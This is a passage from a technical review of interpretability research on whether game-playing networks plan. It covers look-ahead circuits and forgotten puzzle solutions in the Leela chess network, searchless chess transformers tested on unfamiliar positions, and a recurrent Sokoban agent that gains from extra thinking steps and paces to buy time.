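Jenner suspected that Leela sometimes compares several lines, but had only anecdotal evidence. To test this, Cruz needed puzzles in which Leela gave two different first moves a probability of at least 30% each. The reply and the third move in each line had to get at least 70%. One of the lines had to be the principal variation, which could not end in checkmate. The first and third moves of the two lines also had to land on four different squares, so that patching could separate their effects. Of about 4 million puzzles on Lichess, 609 met these conditions.

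In puzzles with two lines, A and B, patching the square of B's third move often made Leela more likely to play A's first move, and vice versa. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with one clear line, and each published chart uses only 36 to 111 puzzles. Cruz concludes that the network considers multiple move sequences.

This is decent evidence that Leela represents both lines. It is weaker evidence that Leela compares them, because the probabilities of all the moves have to add up to 1. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the scores of the two first moves before Leela converts them into probabilities. If no other move has any real chance, the log odds of A's first move are

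$$\ln\frac{p_A}{1-p_A} = \ln\frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_B}} = s_A - s_B.$$

Suppose that patching the square of B's third move lowers $s_B$ by 0.5. The log odds of A then rise by 0.5, even if nothing that affects A's own score has changed, so a network that scored the two moves in isolation would give the same result. One could learn more by measuring $s_A$ directly to see whether it changes when B's line gets worse. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), which studies a network that imitates human players, uses these raw scores because the score of one move does not depend on the alternatives.

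The other evidence suggests that the network mostly processes the lines separately. L12H12 usually carries information from a third move's square to the first move's square within the same line, not between lines. Cruz did see links between lines in a few handmade positions with two different checkmates, but such positions hardly ever arise in real games. Lin and colleagues found a similar separation, which they call parallel reasoning, in the newer network BT4. For each of BT4's top two moves, they identified the 100 features that most influenced it. On average, the two sets shared only 7% of their combined features, although this was far above the 0.17% expected by chance. In positions where BT4 strongly preferred one move, removing a feature changed later features in the same move's set by 67% on average, and those in the other move's set by only 1.8%.

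Representing two lines does not amount to comparing them in the sense required for search, as Taufeeque and colleagues define it. Leela's output does select the move with the highest score, and Cruz's puzzles offer two short plans to select from, but there is no evidence that Leela evaluates where each plan leads. Nobody has shown that a sacrifice gets a high score because the network has worked out that the resulting position is won. Two learned patterns could produce the same kind of selection if each added to the score of its own move and the stronger one determined the choice.

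### Patterns that span several moves

The main objection to all of this work, including the original experiments, is that Leela may rely on learned patterns. The LessWrong user p.b. raised it in 2024, in the comments on Jenner and colleagues' online summary. In p.b.'s account, Leela first learns that knight to g6 is often good when the black king is in the corner, a white piece covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. At first it sometimes plays the move when it doesn't work. With more training it learns the exceptions, such as a black bishop that can drop back to h6 to block the check, or a black knight that guards h4. Leela would then have a very detailed pattern spanning several moves, which it could apply without working through the moves.

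A network like that would pass most of the tests so far. Its pattern includes the rook's safe arrival on h4, so patching that square would impair the network, and a probe could detect the rook's arrival there. According to p.b., the information would be there in either case, and what matters is how it got there. A network that calculates has a general procedure for taking likely moves, working out the resulting positions and assessing them. It can combine simple facts about how pieces move and block into a line that no training game contained. Cruz also concedes that the experiments can't determine whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

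The two hypotheses make different predictions for unfamiliar positions. If Leela relies on patterns, it should fail when a tactic depends on a detail that its training never connected with that tactic, however short the line is. If it calculates, familiarity should matter less, and difficulty should depend on the length of the line and the number of alternatives along the way. Its estimate of its winning chances should also jump when it finds a sacrifice that forces checkmate, because the calculation that finds the move also shows that it wins.

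Jenner argued that pattern recognition and look-ahead differ by degree, with no point at which one turns into the other. A network might learn the g6 sacrifice for those exact squares only, or also for its mirror image on the other side of the board. It might learn that the pawn on h7 can't really protect g6, which would cover captures there by other pieces too. Each of these rules is more general than the last, and Leela probably sits somewhere in the middle of the range. As evidence that it does more than memorise, Jenner pointed to the attention heads, which seem to do the same job across a broad range of positions.

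According to p.b., pattern recognition never becomes calculation, however broad the patterns are. In p.b.'s thought experiment, a network is trained to predict both the best move and whether a position contains a forced checkmate, but one tactical motif is left out of the checkmate examples and kept in the move examples. The network would still learn to predict the right moves for that motif. If it could look ahead, it could follow those moves to the end and detect the checkmate. A pattern matcher could not, because it would have seen no checkmate examples with that motif. Jenner expected the network to pass this test if the motif was narrow, simply because the two predictions would share most of their computation. Jenner was much less sure about a broad motif, such as every checkmate along the back rank.

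### A test on composed problems

Leela already makes two predictions, because its value head estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. This let p.b. run a rough version of the thought experiment. The positions came from Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition, whose members invent problems meant to be hard to guess. Composed positions often look unlike those from games, so they should expose a network that depends on familiar patterns.

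The collection started with 193,704 problems. After p.b. removed those with made-up rules and checked the solutions with the engine Stockfish, 54,424 remained. In many of them, White is winning easily and the difficulty is finding the fastest checkmate, which Leela's training did not reward. So p.b. kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move. In 1,274 of these, White checkmates in fewer than ten moves.

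Leela found the first move in slightly more than half of them. That is impressive for one forward pass, but the details did not look like calculation to p.b.:

- Leela did not find deeper checkmates harder. It solved them somewhat more often than shallow ones.
- When Leela found the first move of a checkmate, it put White's winning chances at about 40% on average, however long the line was. When it missed the move, it put them at about 30%.
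- The estimate depended heavily on material, meaning the total value of each side's pieces. If White was far enough behind, it fell to almost zero, even though White was winning and Leela had chosen the right move.

The winning chances are the strongest part of this. A player who has found a forced checkmate should be nearly certain of winning. Suppose that Leela's estimate is 100% whenever it has worked out the win, and 30% otherwise, as on the problems it missed. If $f$ is the share of solved problems in which it has worked out the win, an average of 40% requires

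$$f + 0.3(1-f) = 0.4,$$

which gives $f \approx 0.14$. On these crude assumptions, Leela understood about one in seven of the problems it solved. Even that may be too generous, because p.b. suspected that the gap between 40% and 30% came from differences between the problems and not from Leela finding the solution.

The result on depth is harder to interpret. As p.b. pointed out, the composer of a short problem has fewer moves to work with and may make the first one more surprising. Short problems may therefore be harder for reasons unrelated to calculation. The pattern is also different in ordinary puzzles. When Lin and colleagues tested BT4 on Lichess checkmates, its accuracy fell steadily from 99.6% on mates in one to 89.0% on mates in three and 70.7% on mates in five. If every move had to be right, longer puzzles would offer more chances to fail, but that wouldn't explain the whole drop,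 since 70.7% over five moves is about 93% per move, still well below 99.6%. One would expect this decline if look-ahead fades with distance, but also if the network is matching patterns, because long patterns are rarer in the training games than short ones.

Jenner replied that the problems may be too hard. In many of them, Leela may not work out the solution and may get the first move right largely by luck, because the move looks natural for some other reason. There would then be no reason to expect a confident evaluation from the value head. Jenner and colleagues had filtered their own puzzles with a weaker network to guard against such luck, and on those puzzles patching had affected the value head too. p.b. had considered the same kind of filtering but feared that critics would accuse them of picking positions that transformers are bad at. A missed problem is also ambiguous, since Sandmann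 and colleagues found that Leela sometimes computes the winning move in its middle layers and then plays a different one.

By the end, the two were closer than the titles of their posts suggest. p.b. accepted that the results fit a mixture in which Leela relies mostly on patterns and look-ahead occasionally helps, but thought they ruled out deliberate calculation as a substantial source of its strength. Jenner thought the test problems were too unusual to rule that out, but found it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and guessed that most of its parameters store knowledge and patterns. They still disagreed about whether there is a point at which a network that learns a real search algorithm starts to discard stored knowledge it no longer needs. p.b. expects one, as in some toy tasks, but doubts that Leela reached it. Jenner also thinks Leela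 would fall short of such a point, but doesn't see why one should exist.

The evidence supports p.b.'s claim that Leela often plays good moves without understanding where they lead. The test is much weaker evidence against the narrower claim that, in some sharp positions, Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one.

### Fine-tuning on helpmates

Another test p.b. suggested was to fine-tune Leela on helpmates, in which the two sides cooperate so that White can checkmate Black as quickly as possible. The pieces move as usual, but much of what a strong player knows about good moves becomes useless or harmful. Leela should adapt quickly if it has a general procedure for looking ahead, because only the aim has changed. If it instead has a vast store of patterns about attack and defence, it should have to learn most of the task from scratch.

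Both p.b. and Jenner expected the result to be difficult to interpret. Jenner predicted that Leela would learn helpmates faster than a network trained from scratch, but mostly for reasons closer to pattern recognition than to search. Leela already represents how the pieces move, which squares they attack and what a checkmate looks like, and this knowledge carries over to helpmates. Fast learning would therefore be consistent with either pattern recognition or search.

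Slow learning wouldn't settle the question either. Leela may have learned to look ahead in a way that assumes the opponent's best reply, whereas in a helpmate Black deliberately helps White give mate. Leela would then have to unlearn part of its look-ahead first. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so even if the fine-tuned network solves helpmates by calculation, it might have acquired that ability during the test. A cleaner test would require some idea of how fast each kind of network should learn, and neither side had one.

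### Searchless transformers and unfamiliar boards

Researchers can also study other chess networks, whose training data are public and can be controlled. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million human games and had Stockfish, which does search, estimate the winning chances of every legal move in every position, producing about 15 billion examples. They trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To play, a program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest prediction, so in this system, at least, the comparison of moves happens in ordinary code outside the network.

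The largest model reached a rating of 2895 against humans in fast games on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Ruoss and colleagues argue that memorisation can't explain this, since only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the training data. That is a good argument against a look-up table, but it has little force against p.b.'s objection, because the patterns p.b. describes are supposed to apply to positions outside the training data too.

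They also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed. More layers might let a network calculate more steps in sequence. Puzzle accuracy was 79.5% with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. A commenter on the summary by Jenner and colleagues took this as a sign that such networks learn only shallow look-ahead. It might be, but the deeper networks were also narrower, which could have cancelled out the benefit of the extra layers.

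Adding an outside search still helps a lot, which suggests that one forward pass leaves much uncalculated. Ruoss and colleagues found that a Leela policy network alone solved 88.6% of the puzzles, while the same system with 400 steps of MCTS solved 99.6%. *Chessformer* reports that a newer Leela network solves 93.5% of a similar set when it plays its most probable move, and 97.2% when a program looks one move ahead by trying each legal move and using the network to evaluate the resulting position.

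In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) report the most direct test on unfamiliar positions. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to imitate Stockfish's preferred moves, after removing from the training data every position that can arise only through pawn promotion, such as one with three white queens. The network completely solved 54.7% of puzzles with such positions, compared with 58.8% of ordinary puzzles, and almost all its moves were legal. A network that could handle only familiar piece combinations should have done worse. But a third queen may play no part in the tactic, in which case the familiar pattern is still on the board.

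The network did much worse when the whole position was unusual. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90% of its moves were legal, but only 2% matched Stockfish's first choice. In tournaments that Mészáros and colleagues ran against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start. Similarly, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) describes the 270-million-parameter model by Ruoss and colleagues as dropping closer to amateur level in Chess960.

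Yet against opponents on Lichess, who were mostly human but included some computers, the network of Mészáros and colleagues had nearly the same rating in both games, 1550 in standard chess and 1571 in Chess960. They suggest that people also rely on patterns and memorised openings, so shuffling the starting pieces weakens them about as much as it weakens the network. Stockfish searches as usual and is not weakened. But early positions rarely contain a forced line to calculate, so Chess960 tests general judgement more than tactical look-ahead, and these results are weaker evidence for pattern recognition than they appear.

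*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) uses positions that come closer to isolating calculation. It places pieces at random and uses fewer pawns, because pawn structures account for most of the familiar patterns, which leaves mainly tactics. The paper tests language models, but the same positions would suit Leela, especially if researchers repeated Cruz's patching on them to see whether future squares still mattered.

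p.b. thought a decisive answer would require either far better interpretability methods or control over the training data. Mészáros and colleagues controlled the training data, but they withheld unusual sets of pieces rather than a tactic. Withholding a tactic would be closer to p.b.'s thought experiment, and by Jenner's reasoning the tactic would have to be broad. If a network trained without any examples of back-rank checkmate still sacrificed a queen to force one, its play would be hard to explain by pattern recognition alone.

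## Chess positions where Leela finds the winning move internally and plays another

When Leela misses a tactic, it may have failed to find the right move, or it may have found it and played another. In the first version of their paper, *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2025), Sandmann and colleagues found correct puzzle solutions that appeared partway through the network and were gone by the end. The revised version, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, argues that in thousands of puzzles Leela's look-ahead finds the winning move, but a learned preference for safe moves overrides it.

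### Reading a move from every layer

Leela normally gives move probabilities only after its last layer. To get them earlier, Sandmann and colleagues adapted the logit lens, a technique that feeds a network's intermediate activations into its output stage as if they were finished. This is simple in most language models, where each layer just adds its results to the residual stream. Leela also rescales the stream after every addition. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream entering layer $\ell$, the layer computes

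$$h'_\ell = \text{Norm}(\alpha h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attention}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})), \qquad h_\ell = \text{Norm}(\alpha h'_\ell + \text{FeedForward}_\ell(h'_\ell)),$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant of about 2.34. To read a move after layer $k$, the researchers set the attention and feed-forward terms of all later layers to zero, keep the rescaling, and pass the result to the ordinary policy output. Other researchers train a separate decoder for each layer, but such decoders learn to reproduce the final output, so they would tend to hide any disagreement with it.

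A tournament then compared the readings from different depths, with 400 games for each pair. The layers are numbered from 0 to 14. The rating was 609 after layer 0, 993 after layer 5 and only 1117 after layer 11. It then rose to 1356 after layer 12, 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 for the full network, so the last three layers account for about 70% of the gain since layer 0. By the Elo formula, the full network should score about 97% against the reading after layer 13. The steep rise begins at layer 12, which contains L12H12, the attention head that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's.

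Leela's preferences can switch between moves from layer to layer instead of settling gradually, so a move's lead at a single layer can mean very little. In one puzzle that Leela solves, Black sacrifices a knight on g3, a pawn takes it, and a rook gives mate on h6, much like the g6 sacrifice with colours reversed. The knight move leads at layer 6, a queen check that loses the queen leads at layers 9 and 10, and a premature rook move leads at layer 12 with 52%. The knight move ends up with 88%.

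### Forgotten puzzles

A forgotten puzzle is one where the correct first move is Leela's top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 of them in the Lichess database, using filters much like those of Jenner and colleagues. They kept only puzzles where Leela gives more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves when shown the position where it is played, so Leela would carry out the attack if the first move were made for it.

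In their main example, Black can force checkmate by taking a piece on f1 with the queen. Leela instead retreats the queen to c8, which loses. The readings for the right move, two losing queen captures and the retreat are as follows:

| Reading after | Queen takes f1 (wins) | Queen takes h2 | Queen takes g3 | Queen to c8 (played) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | 15.0% | 0.02% |
| Layer 6 | 47.9% | 31.0% | 12.3% | 0.02% |
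| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 23.3% | 6.3% | 0.06% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 0.07% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 11.0% | 2.4% |
| Final output | 5.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 37.0% |

The drop is rarely this large. Across all forgotten puzzles, the median probability of the right move is 26% after layer 13 and 16% in the final output. "Forgotten" may also overstate what happens, because a move can lose first place when another move's score rises, even if its own has not fallen.

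In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, meaning that the player falls behind the starting material balance at some point in the line. This is weaker evidence about the cause than it may seem, because these filters also favour sacrifices among puzzles that Leela solves. The first moves are more informative, since the solution begins with a capture, check or sacrifice in 98.3% of cases, and Leela plays a quiet move instead in 68.3%.

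The value head prefers the position after the right move in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles. This shows that Leela can recognise the win once the move is on the board, which takes a separate forward pass, but not that it recognises the win beforehand. Before the move, the value head's average estimate of the winning chance is 21.6% in forgotten puzzles, compared with 63.0% in solved ones. After the right move, the estimate for forgotten puzzles rises to 75.6%. In the example, it rises from 1.4% to 99.8%.

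Sandmann and colleagues explain the low estimate with a standard equation for the value of a position $s$ under a policy $\pi$:

$$V(s) = \sum_m \pi(m \mid s)\, V(s \to m).$$

The value of a position should equal the average value of the positions that follow, weighted by how likely the policy is to choose each one. For forgotten puzzles, this average is a 23.0% chance of winning, close to the value head's estimate of 21.6%, so the policy and value head are consistent with each other. But the value head was trained on games in which a search chose the moves, and that search almost always solves these puzzles, so an accurate estimate would have been much higher. Both outputs therefore miss the win, which counts against the strongest reading of the result, that Leela has established that the sacrifice wins but plays another move anyway.

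### Whether look-ahead fails on these puzzles

Leela's look-ahead still seems to work in the forgotten puzzles, where it finds the winning move internally but plays another. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the original patching, ablation and probing experiments on these puzzles. Patching the third move's target square again had an outsized effect on the log odds of the correct move, which can fall even when that move is no longer top-ranked. In 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for this test, the effect exceeded the 95th percentile of effects from patching a random square.

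In 61.6% of cases, cutting the single L12H12 connection between the third and first moves' squares had a larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 connections. In the example, cutting it lowered the final probability of the right move, the queen capture, from 5.8% to 1.0%, so the look-ahead information was still supporting that move in the final output. Of the four other heads taken from *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, two showed a similar pattern and two had no visible effect.

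In the forgotten puzzles, probes identified the third move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Probes on a randomly initialised network also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so these may be harder to decode. Look-ahead may also be somewhat weaker in these positions, but the experiments rule out a general failure of look-ahead. Leela represents the key future move in most of these puzzles, and the representation raises the probability of the right first move.

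### Whether a shallow rule could find the same moves

Even so, the middle layers might have reached the right move for a simpler reason than calculation. In the example, the queen capture on f1 already ranks first after layer 0, when the network has had only one round of attention and could hardly have calculated a forced checkmate. Four queen captures share 98% of the probability at that point, and three of them lose. A rule like "take something with the queen" would produce this pattern, and the winning capture could rank first by luck.

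A puzzle counts as forgotten if the right move leads at any intermediate layer. Most of those layers play like weak amateurs, so the right move can lead by luck. It still leads after layer 13 in only 3,781 of the 8,648 puzzles, or 44%. In the other 56%, it lost its lead before the final layer, so an override by that layer can't explain every case.

Sandmann and colleagues tested the shallow explanation on 2,068 forgotten puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the right move still ranked first after layer 13. If a rule that ignores future moves had put it there, cutting the L12H12 connection should make little difference. The cut displaced the right move from first place in 29.9% of cases, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the other connections in the head and 5.8% when they cut only the strongest of those. When they also cut the corresponding connection in a second head, L13H3,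 the figure rose to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for a matching control.

These controls matter because the right move was often only narrowly ahead, with a median probability of 39%, so a small disturbance could change the model's choice. The difference is large enough to show that look-ahead was necessary in a good share of the puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues treat the percentages as lower bounds, since the same information can travel by other routes. That is reasonable, but the cases that survived the cuts would also be expected if a shallow rule were enough in many puzzles. In the table, the winning capture pulls far ahead of the losing ones only at layer 12, which contains L12H12. This hints that both processes operate in the example.

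For at least a substantial minority of these puzzles, the test excludes a rule that looks only at the first move. The results do not exclude the memorised multi-move patterns that p.b. described, because the cut would disrupt those too.

### A learned preference for safe moves

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the failures to "safety priors", a learned tendency to choose safe chess moves, such as those that protect the king, keep material or avoid sacrifices. This tendency makes sense in most positions but is a handicap in puzzles, where the winning move is often a sacrifice.

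To look for it, they used hand-written evaluation terms from Stockfish 8, an old version of the engine, such as the safety of one's own king or the threats posed by the opponent. For each legal move $m$, they calculated the change $\Delta c_m$ that the move makes to a term $c$. They then averaged these changes using the move probabilities $\pi_\ell(m)$ at each layer:

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\, \Delta c_m.$$

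Across 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers tended to favour attacking moves, while the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king or reduce the opponent's threats.

That is only a correlation with depth, so they also changed the preference directly. For each evaluation term, they used ordinary positions again to find the direction in the activations that most increases the final policy's preference for it. They then added this direction to the vectors of all 64 squares or subtracted it from them. The best setting reduced the weight Leela gives to the opponent's threats, with a change applied after layer 13 that was half as long as a typical activation vector. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, measured on puzzles not used to choose the setting. With the same setting, Leela solved 71.7%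 of the forgotten puzzles, which were not used to choose it either.

Random directions of the same length helped far less. The main worry is that the edit simply makes Leela more likely to play captures, checks and sacrifices. This alone could recover many of the solutions, since nearly all of them start with such moves. Sandmann and colleagues therefore measured how well each of 31 evaluation terms distinguishes these types of move, and found that the terms that distinguish them better also tend to steer better (correlations of 0.37 and 0.45). Three of the four safety-related terms still worked clearly better than this relation predicts. The fourth, the safety of the player's own king, worked only slightly better than predicted.

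The results on the general set suggest that the edit does more than uncover suppressed solutions. With the edit, Leela solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and lost 129 it had previously solved. The gains included 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in that set, but also 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. These figures imply that about 450 of the 10,000 puzzles were forgotten, roughly two-fifths of Leela's failures. The puzzles that no layer had solved had no earlier correct answer to restore, so a general push towards aggressive moves must explain at least some of the improvement. The recovery rate is much higher for forgotten puzzles, though, as expected if Leela had already found part of the solution.

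Steering at layer 2 gives some further support to the idea of an override. In the 240 forgotten puzzles that Leela recovered this way, the right move's probability hardly changed through the middle layers, and about three-quarters of the gain in its log odds came in the final layer. The early edit seems to have worked mainly by weakening the final layer's override of the right move, without producing a better solution in the earlier layers.

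Lin and colleagues used a different method and found a similar bias in BT4, a newer network. In the position where White's queen can mate on h7, the network's first choice is a pawn capture on g7, at 35.8%. They traced the mistake to features that give too much weight to the defensive role of White's pawn on g2. This is only one position, but the explanation is similar to the one for forgotten puzzles.

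### Having an algorithm and acting on it

Sandmann and colleagues ran the original training search on every forgotten puzzle to test whether training had taught Leela to reject these sacrifices. On average, the search put 93.1% of its tries on the right move, so training on these positions would have taught Leela to play it. The reading after layer 13 was closer to the search's distribution of tries than the final output was in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3% of solved ones. The final layer therefore helps a great deal overall but does harm in a particular minority of positions. Leela is most likely applying a preference that worked well in training to positions it never saw there.

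With its usual search program, Leela finds the right first move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles after examining 8 positions and in 97.8% after examining 800. The search can find the sacrifice even though the policy ranked it too low, because the value head rates the resulting position as winning.

Sandmann and colleagues conclude that finding an algorithm inside a network is not enough to predict what the network will do. Their evidence supports this, since someone who knew only about the look-ahead circuit would wrongly expect Leela to capture on f1 in the example. A wrong move also does not show that the network failed to represent the right line. Such mismatches make it harder to infer from a network's choices what objective, if any, it has.

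It is less clear that the network ever reaches a solution and then rejects it. The logit lens extracts a move from an unfinished computation, whereas Leela selects a move only at the end. Look-ahead may simply raise a sacrifice's score while other learned preferences lower it, by amounts that vary between positions. If so, predicting Leela's move requires knowing how strongly each process affects the final score. Sandmann and colleagues have shown that the safety preference can outweigh look-ahead, but they have not identified the components that implement that preference.

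## A Sokoban agent that solves more levels when given time to think

The Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) learned Sokoban purely from rewards, with no search to imitate, unlike Leela. Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced it in *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) to test whether a fairly ordinary network could learn to plan this way.

### The game and its rewards

In Sokoban, the player moves around a grid and has to push every box onto a target. Moving into a box pushes it one square, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The player can't pull boxes. The levels in the main DRC studies have 8 by 8 playable squares, four boxes and four targets. The agent sees the whole board, and moves have no random effects.

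Some pushes are therefore impossible to undo. A box pushed into a corner stays there, and unless the corner is a target, the level becomes unsolvable. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels around a less obvious trap. One box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box stands next to another target at the far end. Pushing the near box straight onto its target is tempting but seals the corridor. The agent has to push that box out of the way instead, so that it can get in and deal with the far box many moves later.

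The rewards make the trap more tempting. Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024), in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC with a reward of +1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off, +10 for solving the level and −0.1 for every step. (This is the first version of the paper by Taufeeque and colleagues, which supplied the definitions of a plan and of search.) A four-box level solved in 30 steps earns 4 + 10 − 3 = 11 if no box leaves its target. In the corridor level, the wrong push earns 1 immediately but loses the 10 for solving the level.

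The step penalty matters here because every step spent waiting reduces the agent's reward. Guez et al. and Bush et al. both list a penalty of only 0.01, so waiting reduced their agents' reward much less.

### How DRC(3,3) chooses a move

The main agent is DRC(3,3), which has three recurrent layers and performs three ticks for each action. Each layer is a ConvLSTM, a network with a memory laid out like the board: 32 numbers for every square. The agent chooses a move as follows:

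1. Two convolutional layers encode the picture of the board as a grid with 32 numbers per square. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter everywhere, so it treats a box in one place like a box in another.
2. The first recurrent layer updates its memory, using the encoded board and the top layer's previous output. The second layer then does the same with the first layer's output, and the third with the second's. This is one tick.
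3. The three layers run twice more on the same board, with the same weights.
4. A final component turns the third layer's output into a probability for each move and an estimate of future reward. The agent moves, and its memory carries over to the next step.

If $c$ is a layer's old memory and $g$ the new content it has computed, the update is

$$c' = f \odot c + i \odot g, \qquad h = o \odot \tanh(c'),$$

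where $\odot$ multiplies the grids number by number. The network computes the gates $f$, $i$ and $o$ afresh at every tick. They control how much old memory it keeps, how much new content it adds and how much of the result $h$ it passes on. A layer can therefore hold information on a square for many steps, or revise it at any tick.

Three layers and three ticks give nine rounds of computation per step. The recurrent filters cover 3 by 3 squares, so information travels about one square per round. A shortcut also sends every square a summary of the whole board, but a summary can't easily convey a winding route. If the network traces routes square by square, a long route may take more than one step.

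The replicated network has 1.29 million parameters. Guez and colleagues list 2.04 million, but Garriga-Alonso and colleagues confirmed with them that the two networks are comparable in size and that some of the published counts were typographical errors. Most of the parameters are in the final component. The three recurrent layers have about 446,000 in total, or 149,000 each, estimated by comparing the replication's counts for networks with one and three layers.

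Training only makes rewarded moves more likely and improves the estimate of future reward. The agent is neither built nor trained to predict the next board.

### Performance and generalisation

Guez and colleagues deliberately judged planning by behaviour. They argued that an agent that plans should cope with new situations, learn from limited data and do better with more time to think. They compared the DRC with ordinary networks and with three designs that have planning built in. I2A simulates possible futures with a learned model, ATreeC has the structure of a search tree, and VIN imitates a classical planning method called value iteration. The table gives the share of unseen levels each one solved:

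| Agent | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (convolutional, no memory) | 14% | 96% |
| Simpler convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | 21% | 83% |
| LSTM (memory not laid out as a grid) | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | 12% | 56% |

The I2A result is lower than the 90% its designers had reported. Guez and colleagues attribute this partly to testing on separate levels and partly to training I2A's model from scratch alongside the agent. *Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) extended the comparison to newer agents. At 50 million steps, the original DRC solved 93% of levels, close to the 95% solved by the paper's own agent, which learns how to use a learned model. The other agents, including MuZero, solved at most 45%.

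Chung and colleagues suspect that the DRC does so well because its architecture suits the game. The ordinary LSTM also had three layers and three ticks but did poorly, which supports this. The DRC has no built-in search procedure, but its memory is shaped like the board, which is a considerable advantage in a game where boxes move one square at a time.

Memorised solutions could hardly explain how well DRC(3,3) generalises. When Guez and colleagues trained it on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on unseen levels than on the training levels. The gap was 33.5 points for DRC(1,1), which has one layer and one tick. When tested with seven boxes after training with four, DRC(3,3) lost only 3.5% in performance, compared with 18.5% for DRC(1,1) and a reported 34% for I2A.

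Rules of thumb can generalise too, however. In the replication, the DRC solved 42.8% of the hardest set of levels and the ResNet 26.2%, which seems to favour a network that can continue a computation from one step to the next. But Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also compared versions of the two networks saved during training, and found that those that did equally well on ordinary levels did about equally well on harder ones. Success on hard levels is therefore not a distinctive sign of recurrent planning. (The ResNet may also plan, within a single forward pass.)

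### What extra thinking time does

The most suggestive result comes from thinking steps, in which the agent sees the same board again and its chosen action is not carried out. Each one gives DRC(3,3) three more ticks before it acts. Guez and colleagues added up to ten thinking steps at the start of each medium-difficulty level. These were levels that a weaker DRC, with its memory erased at every step, had failed to solve in ten attempts. The DRC networks solved about 5% more of them with the added steps, while the ordinary LSTM did not improve.

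Later papers often give the gain as 4.7 points, but they disagree about where the number comes from. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* attributes it to Guez and colleagues, with the first observation repeated ten times. The original text gives only "about 5%". The 4.7 figure matches the replication, where the solve rate on 50,000 medium levels rose from 76.6% to 81.3% with six thinking steps, the best of the numbers tested (up to 16).

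Thinking time helped the agent overall but hurt it on some levels. With six thinking steps, it solved an additional 6.87% of the levels but failed on 2.23% that it had solved without them. These were about 29% of its earlier failures and about 3% of its earlier successes. The agent also solved 19% of the levels in fewer steps and 5% in more. In one larger level from another collection, it succeeds with up to 16 thinking steps and fails with 32 or more. A search program that kept the best plan it had found would not get worse by running longer, so the network uses the time in a less orderly way.

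Time to think helps most in levels where acting too quickly leads to failure. The agent that Bush and colleagues studied solved none of the 200 corridor levels without thinking steps, but solved the vast majority when given enough of them. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary levels. In levels that their agent solved only when given time to think, it took longer to place the first three boxes but placed the fourth sooner. Without that time, it had apparently rushed the easy boxes and blocked the last one. Levels that needed more thinking steps also tended to have longer optimal solutions.

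The gain from extra thinking time appears within the first 70 million of about 2 billion training steps. It then keeps growing on the hardest levels but slowly shrinks on medium ones. It may shrink because the agent's initial choices improve, so it needs less time, or because the agent learns to make time to think without being given it.

### Walking in circles

In one medium level, the agent walks down and up repeatedly before touching a box, then plays a correct solution. When given six thinking steps first, it goes straight to the first box and plays the same solution. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues call the walking "pacing" and suggest that the agent does it to gain time to compute. In the medium levels, they found 13,702 cycles, in which the game returns to an earlier state.

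A four-step cycle incurs 0.4 in penalties. Training also discounts rewards by 3% for each step of delay, so the cycle reduces the value of all later rewards by about 11% ($0.97^4 \approx 0.89$). One would expect training to eliminate such cycles unless they brought some benefit.

Several findings suggest that the benefit is time:

- Most cycles begin within the first five steps, when the agent has had the least time to compute. Six forced thinking steps remove about 75% of these early cycles.
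- When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then played exactly as before for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. In 82% of cases, it also started no new cycle for as long as the old one had lasted.
- A probe that reads the agent's planned box pushes becomes accurate faster during cycles. Its F1 score, which penalises both wrong and missed predictions, rises by 1.40 points per step in cycles and 0.84 points in comparable steps elsewhere.

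The replacement experiment is the most convincing of these because it compares the same level with and without the circling. If the agent circled to reach a better position or to see something new, standing still would not be a substitute. The probe result is weaker because its comparison steps come from the same stage of play but from levels where the agent was not circling at that point. The agent's plans may have had more room to improve in the levels where it circled.

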